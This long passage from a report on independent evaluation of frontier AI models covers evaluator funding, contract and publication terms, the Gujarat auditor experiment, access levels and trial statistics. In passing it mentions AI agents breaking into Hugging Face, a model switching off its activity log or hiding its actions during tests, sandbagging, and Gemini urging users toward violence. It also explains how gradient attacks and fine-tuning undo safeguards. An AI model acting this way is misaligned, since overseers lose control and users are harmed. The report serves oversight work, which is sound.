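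Evaluators learn by working with unreleased models, and developers decide who gets access to them. A new organisation therefore needs a track record to get access, but it can't build one without working on these models. Developers make this worse when they don't name the evaluators they have used, since other companies then can't find them. Legal risk may put off even established evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an auditor could face liability far larger than its fee, for example if a developer sues over a report that hurts its share price. Auditors might then turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an independent check.

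### Lack of resources and lack of control

Money and training will not make evaluators independent if someone else decides what they may test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looks at 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. For each project, it considers who decided what to test and how ("design authority") and who controlled the computers, data, funding and access to models ("infrastructure authority"). Three researchers classified every project separately and then settled their disagreements.

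Only two projects reached high independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that works on speech recognition, designed its own evaluation and used a Hewlett Foundation grant to rent or run powerful chips for about 20 hours. The South African project SAfriSenti had no outside funding. It combined its institutions' hardware with commercial cloud services, but relied on volunteers to label data. Both teams controlled their resources for at least the life of the project.

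African researchers also designed IrokoBench and AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages. But AfroBench relied on temporary credits from two technology providers, and IrokoBench on credits or other short-term support from five sources. Adan and colleagues rated both as only partly independent. Neither team had secured the computing power to repeat its tests on later models.

A fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona shows that a lack of computing power is not always the obstacle. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and ten African clinicians and researchers became co-authors for collecting images, but none had a role in the design or analysis. The whole study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so more computing credits would not have changed who controlled it.

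Adan and colleagues acknowledge that infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical conclusions. In these cases, however, authority over the design was never enough on its own to produce more than partial independence.

To check whether the pattern was limited to poorer countries, the researchers looked at three joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes, most of whose ten members are in rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the February 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July it was designing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but a lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools.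 There is no documented record of Canada's institute running the models either. National income therefore can't fully explain who ran them, though it is unclear from the documents whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

This division of work may have affected the results. In the July exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring system, and no Indian institute belonged to the network. The study cannot show that different arrangements would have prevented the errors.

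Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and have the right to publish. They also want dedicated computers and multi-year funding instead of grants that end with each project.

### Ways to increase the supply

Developers can pay outsiders to build tests. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* describes one such programme, which Anthropic launched after calling the existing landscape "limited". At launch, it was unclear how Anthropic would share the resulting tests with other companies. Such grants can produce useful tools quickly, but the company chooses which risks receive attention. Developers also give evaluators free credits. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute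 (AVERI), which promotes independent audits and refuses cash from frontier developers, accepts credits from six technology companies. Credits reduce the cost of a test, but evaluators cannot pay salaries with them.

Philanthropy gives evaluators more freedom to choose their subjects. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, credits FAR.AI with discovering that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence even though it refused a direct request to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has a reason to praise its own grantee, but its account describes a specific fault and how it was fixed. Philanthropic funding also depends on a few donors who can change their priorities, and nobody has to replace them if they do.

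A shared fund could be steadier. Koivula and Tlaie point to the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and it grew into a wider system of technical inspection. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested a modern version in which companies pay into a pool but cannot select their auditors. Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding in the long term. The comparison with boilers is limited because very few companies develop frontier models, so one or two large contributors could dominate a fund unless somebody independent ran it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that even a small levy on the industry could pay for a large expansion, but finds little evidence yet on which funding model works best.

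Government institutes offer the most secure public capacity, and the UK's budget shows what a determined government can build, but not every government has done so. Founders Pledge believes the EU's AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the standards it is responsible for, and that nonprofits have stepped in to help. METR has a contract to advise the office on assessing loss of control. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private organisations perform most audits under public supervision, partly because officials may struggle to keep up with the technology and partly to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. Governments would still need enough of their own experts to recognise a bad audit.

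Consultancies can supply more staff. Anthropic is using employees of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test safeguards and model alignment. Big firms are used to handling confidential client information, and they can survive losing a contract more easily than a nonprofit with 20 employees. But their general consultants are unlikely to know how to elicit a model's hidden abilities, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends partnerships between large professional firms and specialist evaluators. These partnerships would work only if the specialists controlled the technical judgements and the large firm did more than put its name on a small subcontractor's work.

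An accreditation scheme would help developers and regulators recognise competent evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, includes a role for independent verification organizations. Under the original proposal by the policy nonprofit Fathom, these organizations would need a government licence. But accreditation does not create evaluators, and a demanding scheme could at first reduce the number allowed to work. It also requires agreement on what counts as good work. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An examination based on today's methods could soon be out of date.

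The most direct remedy is to train more evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests recruiting university researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and may welcome the income. They could begin with limited tasks on an experienced team before seeking accreditation. But their teachers would have to come from the same few organisations that are busy testing models. A funder that wants more evaluators in two years should therefore pay for the teachers' time as well as for new posts.

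### Requiring audits before there are enough auditors

Critics of early legal requirements for audits worry that the audits would be superficial. If every developer needs one by the same date and only a few organisations can do it well, developers who cannot hire those organisations will hire whoever is available. Auditors will be tempted to repeat a standard checklist for as many clients as possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports wider auditing but accepts this point, and warns that requirements the market cannot meet encourage corner-cutting. A poor audit can also do more damage than no audit, because customers and officials may relax their own checks.

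The reply is that qualified evaluators will not appear until there is demand for them. Investors have little reason to finance an audit firm without customers, and researchers have little reason to train for jobs that don't exist. Recent growth gives this argument some support. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital" as political interest increases.

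METR's experience only partly supports it. Its fundraising shows that money can arrive within months, but donors committed that money without any law requiring METR's services. Its staff has also grown much more slowly than its funding, from the 20 people TIME counted to at most 50. Finding or training experienced evaluators takes longer than persuading donors.

A legislature can reduce the risk by enacting the audit requirement early and delaying the first audits, as Illinois has done. It can also start with modest requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that evaluators could not provide the highest level of assurance to every frontier developer at once, but that people already working in or near the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels. The paper recommends that independent groups publish figures on audit capacity and quality at least quarterly. Regulators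 could use those figures to decide when to raise the required level, and would have reason to wait if the number of audits grew faster than the number of people able to do them well.

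## Agreeing on payment, independence and publication

Once a developer has found an evaluator, the two sign a contract. Charnock and colleagues say it should cover access rights, security and the handling of information, conflicts of interest, and legal protection. The contract determines how free the evaluator is to report unfavorable findings, but readers of the evaluation rarely see it. OpenAI did publish excerpts from its agreements in November 2025.

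### Who selects the evaluator and sets the scope

The developer normally chooses the evaluator and can choose another next time, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason not to annoy the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators so that a team does not grow too close to one company over repeated engagements. But each new team must learn the company's systems, and in a field this small, only one or two other teams may know the subject.

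The scope clause specifies which versions of the model the evaluator will test, for which risks and for how long. A developer can get an honest but misleadingly favourable report by keeping the scope narrow. If the contract covers only a model's ability to write attack code, for example, the evaluator may have no right to report that the model hid its actions during the test.

Agreeing on the scope in advance stops the company from narrowing it when early results look bad. But Charnock and colleagues warn that it is hard to foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need, so the contract also needs a way to extend the work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, needed more time than they had planned when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had planned two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent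 reviews*, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If a contract had limited them to two days, they would have had to rely on incomplete records.

### Who pays

OpenAI pays its assessors directly, subsidises their use of its models, or both. Payment never depends on the result, but the hope of another contract can still give an evaluator an incentive to write a reassuring report. This incentive is stronger when the evaluator has less other income. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the cost of a first-level audit at up to $600,000. At that price, one audit a year would provide a fifth of the income of a nonprofit with a $3 million budget, and three for the same developer would provide more than half.

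Some evaluators, including METR, refuse fees. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, and it wants AI evaluation to resemble larger, well-established industries. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but someone else then has to pay the staff. If every evaluator refused, donors would in effect subsidise safety testing for very rich companies.

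Adan and colleagues treat free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them at its discretion, but treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts. They also draw on earlier research into "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access. A contract could reduce this pressure by granting a fixed amount of credit at the start and letting the evaluator use it for some months after publication.

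Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund instead. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members and provide the initial funding. Because the Forum represents the developers, it would be well placed to collect contributions but a poor choice to distribute them. A compulsory levy would protect evaluators' independence better, because a company could not stop paying after a bad report.

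| Payment model | Who can cut off the money | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | The developer | The evaluator may depend on the next contract |
| Free credits without a fee | The developer | Credits don't pay salaries, and the evaluator may be unable to repeat its tests once they stop |
| No payment of any kind | Donors or a government | Few organisations can afford it |
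| Voluntary fund | Each contributor, for its own share | Large contributors may influence who gets the work |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature | It needs a law and an independent body to distribute the money |

Changing who pays does not by itself change who chooses the evaluator.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their emissions. For a treatment group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and included checks on their work. The researchers compared these plants with others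 that stayed under the old system.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true figures were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully and falsely reported a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants in this group also reduced their pollution.

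The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so the overall comparison does not show how much each contributed. An AI developer that paid into a central fund but still chose its own evaluators might not get the same benefit.

The conflict of interest in Gujarat closely resembles the one in AI evaluation, because in both cases the firm chooses its auditor and often pays it. The clustering of results just below the limit also matters for AI evaluation, because a score slightly below a capability threshold can spare a developer expensive safeguards. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results, but the Gujarat finding supports the Frontier Model Forum's advice to repeat tests when results are close to a threshold.

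Random assignment would be harder to copy. If only two teams can test for biological risks, a draw does little more than determine which goes first. It could still determine who checks the first team's work.

AI evaluations are also harder to check than emissions inspections. An inspector can return to a chimney, measure again and compare the result with a legal limit. Two honest AI evaluators may report different abilities for the same model because one is better at eliciting them, and no instrument can be used to determine which is right. A checker can more easily verify narrower points, for example by rerunning the same prompts on the same checkpoint or comparing the report's figures with the test records.

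The audits in Gujarat were part of environmental regulation, whereas most AI developers invite evaluators voluntarily and could respond to stricter terms by not inviting any. Random assignment and central payment would therefore work best if developers were also legally required to undergo evaluation.

### Who approves the report

OpenAI's published excerpts show how much a company can control after testing ends. One clause lets the evaluator use its work for research, teaching and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, it discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission, and the evaluator submits every publication to OpenAI for written approval.

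OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit its approval to those two grounds, set a deadline for a decision, or include an appeal process for the evaluator. Other parts of the contracts may contain such limits, but the published wording would not stop OpenAI from delaying a report until after a launch or rejecting it because of its conclusion.

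The definition of confidential information gives the company further control. It covers unreleased models and their outputs, including anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. The definition expressly includes individual versions and snapshots of a model.

Suppose an evaluator tests an early checkpoint and finds that the model switches off its own activity log in 4 of 100 runs. The developer retrains the model, and the released version never does this in 100 runs. Under OpenAI's wording, the evaluator could submit the second result for approval like any other publication. It would also need permission to disclose the first, because the developer never released the early checkpoint publicly. Readers might then learn that the model passed without learning that an earlier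 version failed and the developer had to correct it.

The definition matters even more for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators often measure these on a helpful-only model, which the developer does not release, so the results remain confidential even after the ordinary version goes on sale. Results for a model that the developer decides never to launch also remain confidential.

Another excerpt defines confidential information more broadly, to include the terms of the agreement and any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the evaluator obtains through the work. Read literally, this would require an evaluator to get permission before telling readers about the approval requirement. OpenAI does not always insist on this, since METR disclosed both the requirement and its non-disclosure agreement in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

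The excerpts also allow the evaluator to disclose information that is already public, that it already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else. One passage ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. Two years is too long for a finding to influence the release it concerns. The same passage exempts findings from non-commercial research on the publicly available version of a model. The excerpts call the evaluator "Supplier" in some places and "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in others, which suggests that they come from different contracts, so an evaluator bound by the strictest passage may not benefit from the most generous one.

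The evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts expressly allows the evaluator to warn a regulator or another company on its own initiative. This is a serious gap, because an evaluator might discover a danger to people outside the company that no law yet requires it to disclose. A better contract would name the public authorities that the evaluator may always contact.

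OpenAI could withhold material under these clauses, but it has approved detailed reports, including those by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on the earlier model o1.

### Why developers want to review reports

Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the companies worry outside staff could take proprietary information to a rival. Evaluators reply that they already protect such information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

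Even with good security, the developer and evaluator still need to agree on what the report may include. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, a new training method might make a model's chain of thought a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. If the method is a trade secret, a narrow redaction would remove its description but keep the warning about the chain of thought, which readers need.

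A less controversial reason for secrecy is that some details are dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. In a summary of that argument, the AI Security Institute describes an exception called "selective disclosure", under which evaluators may withhold test data on weapons or cyberattacks and details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing this material could help attackers or let the tests leak into the training of later models. Evaluators can leave out such details and still report how dangerous the model is, so this reason does not justify letting the developer control the conclusion.

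Letting the developer review a report for factual accuracy can improve it, because the developer knows its systems better than any outsider does. A right to comment is enough for this, and the developer needs a right of approval only if it wants to make the final decision about the report's contents. With a right to comment, the developer could send corrections, the evaluator could decide which to accept, and the developer could publish its remaining objections.

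METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As quoted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. Approving individual pieces of evidence gives a company less power than approving a whole text, but a conclusion may look weak if the company doesn't approve the fact that best supports it.

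Even an evaluator that controls its conclusions may soften them. METR and Redwood said they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two nonprofits said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that their drafting, editing and redacting were influenced by concern that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. A publication clause cannot remove that pressure as long as developers can choose whether to invite evaluators.

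### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

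Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

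Anthropic's reply partly confirms the report, since the company kept a right of approval over newcomers. OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with its 2025 contract excerpts, which require written approval before any publication. OpenAI may have changed its terms, or it may have meant that it still holds these rights but uses them with restraint. It could clear this up by publishing its current clauses. Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, but it also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

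Reuters reported that Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier and has similar rights.

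The first tier works as a probationary period. Some caution towards an untested organisation is reasonable, but SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Because Anthropic decides when probation ends, an evaluator has most reason to please it during its first assignments. Fixed criteria for moving up a tier, such as completing two reviews without a leak, would reduce this incentive.

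Outside rules did not resolve the dispute. The White House Accord includes independent evaluation among its four measures but does not specify how companies should conduct it. In a public letter, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

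### Who can end the work

OpenAI's excerpts contain no clause on ending an evaluation early. Charnock and colleagues list terms for revoking access as a possible security measure. A company needs to be able to shut down a stolen account at once, but the same power would let it stop a test that was going badly.

A contract could allow immediate suspension for a stated security reason and require notice and written reasons in every other case. The evaluator should be free to report that the work ended early and to publish what it had already found. It should also be able to withdraw, and explain why, if the company doesn't provide the promised access.

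An evaluator can do little with these rights if the company controls the evidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that giving the developer too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the evaluator's independence. If the notes exist only on a company laptop, the evaluator loses them when its access ends. The two sides could agree at the start that the evaluator keeps a copy, or that someone they both trust stores one securely.

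### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum terms for the whole field. Its launch event, announced on Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* page, included speakers from METR, SecureBio and AVERI. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, is titled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). Its lead author is Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of US CAISI.

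Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions, which affect the contract as follows:

- **Technical access.** The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internals. A contract that allowed only a list of prompts approved in advance would not meet this condition.
- **Computing power.** The evaluator needs enough for iterative and exploratory testing. It must be able to run a test, learn from the result and try a different version.
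- **Time.** The evaluator needs long enough for a thorough assessment. The few days that UK AISI and Apollo Research had for Claude Sonnet 4.5 look hard to defend under this condition.
- **Analytic autonomy.** The evaluator decides on the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. A developer could still redact a trade secret, but a right to approve the whole text conflicts with this condition if the developer uses it to change the emphasis or the conclusion.
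- **Transparency about methods.** The evaluator explains how it carried out the work, so that readers can judge whether the evidence supports the findings.

An evaluator can adopt AEF-1 without the developer's consent, but can meet most of its conditions only if the developer cooperates. SecureBio says that in every model assessment it follows a set of principles that expand on the standard. When a developer offers less than the standard, an evaluator that works this way can point to a shared minimum, which is easier than arguing for each term separately, but it still has to be willing to turn the work down.

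Adan and colleagues point out that the standard applies to a particular evaluation and assumes the evaluator already has enough access to carry it out. An organisation could therefore meet AEF-1 once and still be unable to repeat its tests on the next model.

### Judging the independence of a published evaluation

Readers can check many of these points only if the evaluator discloses them. METR does so in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report. METR says it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions and includes a section on redaction decisions. The purpose of the test matters too. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends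 stating which risks or opportunities a test addresses and what kind of use it represents, such as use by an ordinary customer or a malicious expert.

When a developer has the right to approve a report, the report's reassuring findings deserve more caution than its critical ones. The critical findings are fairly credible because the developer had a reason to remove them and did not, but readers cannot know whether the developer removed others.

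| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | An independent body, or the developer under published criteria | The developer, for reasons it does not explain |
| Who paid? | The report lists fees, credits and other business, and their share of the evaluator's income | The report calls the evaluator independent but gives no details |
| Who set the scope? | The evaluator chose its questions and could add more | The developer set a narrow task |
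| What did the evaluator examine? | The report names the model versions, documents and time available | The report mentions only "access" |
| Does the report cover earlier versions? | It includes failures that the developer later fixed | It covers only the released version |
| Who had the last word on the text? | The evaluator, after hearing the developer's comments | The developer, or the report does not say |
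| What did the developer remove? | The report marks each redaction, gives the reason and says whether it affects the conclusions | The report does not mention redactions |
| Did anyone check the results? | Another team repeated a sample of the tests | Readers have to rely on one team |
| Did the evaluator finish the work? | Yes, or it explains why not | Planned tests are missing without explanation |

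## Choosing how much access to the model to give

The contract also settles what an evaluator can do with the model, which limits the conclusions its tests can support. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that closer scrutiny requires deeper access, and later calls for deeper access build on their argument. As far as the public knew at the time, outside evaluators of the leading private models had mostly seen only inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues compare this to judging a computer program without reading or changing its source code. They also conclude that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

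Much of this literature comes from a small group of researchers. Three of the paper's 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which wants deeper access for its own tests, and Casper later helped write the paper by Charnock and colleagues. Their technical claims are easier to check than their motives, and experiments since 2024 have tested some of those claims.

### The ladder of access

At the lowest level of access, the evaluator uses the public product like any other customer. This shows what the public can get out of the model without the developer having to reveal anything new. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for sound statistics. The evaluator also finds any dangers only after the product has been released.

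An evaluator can query a model before release by sending it inputs through an application programming interface (API) and studying the outputs. Testing at this stage gives the developer time to act on the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit. The same tests work on models with very different designs, and they produce concrete evidence about the system itself. An evaluator who can also switch off the filters around the model can tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

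Access exposes the developer's unreleased product to the evaluator and the evaluator's questions to the developer. A developer that kept the questions could train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators API access with settings that prevent the company from storing the content. Evaluators also have to trust that the API runs the agreed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions the problem of verifying whether a model has changed, for instance because the developer compressed it to reduce running costs.

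The raw chain of thought can reveal sandbagging, but finding no sign of a problem in it is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached them. The chain of thought also shows how the developer has taught the model to reason, and a rival could train its own model on the text. Some experiments require the evaluator to delete or insert sentences in the chain of thought before the model continues, which ordinary querying does not allow.

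A helpful-only version of a model lacks the refusals that interfere with capability tests, but this also makes it dangerous to share with evaluators. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack.

Log-probabilities show how close a model came to giving a different answer. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a raw score, or logit, z for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

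pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. An evaluator who can only query the model sees which tokens it picked. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can also see how likely the alternatives were. Suppose a model begins a dangerous answer with a particular token once in 10,000 attempts. The evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, but could read the probability of 0.0001 from a single response if the API reports that token. Reading probabilities works less well for long tasks, where a model can reach the same bad outcome in countless ways. An analyst can also use log-probabilities to work out trade secrets, such as the model's size and architecture.

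Fine-tuning lets the evaluator train the model further on its own examples and look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. The results matter most for models that customers can retrain, but they also indicate what a thief could do with a stolen copy. If the evaluator's training data or methods leaked, other people could use them to bypass the safeguards. The developer can allow fine-tuning without handing over the model's parameters, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API. Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box access" when auditors can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters.

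Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. An evaluator with access to them can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in them. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. An evaluator who sees just the model's outputs can only check whether the answers look even-handed. If a probe cannot detect from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the evaluator has stronger evidence that the model will not adapt its answers to the user's views. A weak probe can miss information that is present, so the evaluator also has to show that the probe works on models known to pander.

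Gradients measure how much a tiny change to each input or parameter would change a model's output. Evaluators can use them to search for inputs that break the model's safeguards, which is usually far more efficient than guessing. The inputs they find often look like gibberish that human testers wouldn't think to type. Keeping gradients secret gives only partial protection, because an attacker can use the gradients of an openly available model to find such an input and then try it on a closed model. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 worked this way.

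Access to activations and gradients carries the greatest risk of theft, because someone could use them to reconstruct the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues think a developer could share a small subset of the parameters fairly safely, but that the products of parameters and activations might be enough for a reconstruction. They suggest letting developers object to a particular request and having someone rule on the objection. Developers can also confine this work to controlled environments. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) matches types of access to their risks.

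In steering, the evaluator also changes the activations while the model is running. The evaluator records the activations for pairs of texts that differ in one concept and subtracts one set from the other. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens the concept. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes how evaluators could use such vectors to promote caution, for example, and measure the change in the model's answers. In an alignment test, an evaluator can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse.

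An evaluator could misuse steering to weaken a model's refusals, but a developer can offer steering without giving full access to the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for "steerable endpoints", which provide access to a model with the developer's own steering method built in. The evaluator could turn the steering on and off without seeing the underlying activations.

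### The three access levels and the EU code

Charnock and colleagues group most of these steps into three access levels. The levels also cover the information and time an evaluator receives, but the table lists only model access. Each level includes everything in the levels above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might be suitable | Matching standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
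| AL1 | Querying before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters that can be switched off | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | Significant jumps in capability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters; fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that training minimises) | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results | "More innovative" |

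The code allows for three standards of "appropriate" access. "Best practice" means what developers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" processes go beyond it. The authors matched access levels to these standards based on their interpretation, and they expect the matches to change as practice changes.

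They infer their case for AL1 from another part of the code, Measure 3.5, which requires a company to give outsiders who monitor a model after release access to its chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providing the same access before release would cost about as much and carry similar risks, so they conclude that the code probably requires it then too. A company could answer that the drafters would have stated this requirement if they had intended it.

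Developers have at various times offered parts of AL2, including fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given the British and American institutes details of their filters, including scores. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. These precedents suggest that each part is feasible, but they come from different companies and years, so an evaluator that asks for all of AL2 at once is still making an unusual request.

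The code itself supports giving more than AL1 for risky models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* states in its recitals that appropriate measures will often require methods that are at least state of the art, unless the company can conclusively rule out a risk with a less advanced method. It also calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. A company would therefore struggle to defend AL1 for a model near a dangerous threshold.

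The place of activations in this scheme is disputed. Charnock and colleagues count viewing some activations as grey-box access but leave it out of AL2. Writing in January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Four months later, Apollo Research and AVERI issued a joint statement urging governments to include activations in the state of the art for evaluations of loss of control. Apollo would benefit from such a rule. But by then Anthropic was already using activations in its own tests and relying on them in a system card, so it is hard to argue that the method is too experimental for outside evaluators.

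### How many trials it takes to find a rare behaviour

Outside evaluators do much of their work by running a model many times and counting what happens. Simple arithmetic shows how far this can take them. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of trials, the chance that one trial does not show it is 1 − p. The chance that n independent trials all fail to show it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

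1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs with probability p in each trial, the evaluator needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) trials, which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

An evaluator who runs only 100 trials has less than a 10% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 trials. Running 3,000 trials raises that chance to about 95%. This is quick with short questions, but if each trial is a task that takes an agent an hour, 3,000 trials take 125 days of running time, so the evaluator has to run many at once.

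An evaluator that never sees a behaviour in 3,000 trials can conclude with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 trials. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost 1,000 incidents a day.

Even this conclusion assumes that the trials are independent. An evaluator that runs 30 scenarios 100 times each has run 3,000 trials but tested only 30 situations, so it will miss any behaviour that only other situations trigger. The conclusion also assumes that the evaluator recognises the behaviour when it happens. If its scoring method misses half of the cases, it needs about 6,000 trials instead of 3,000.

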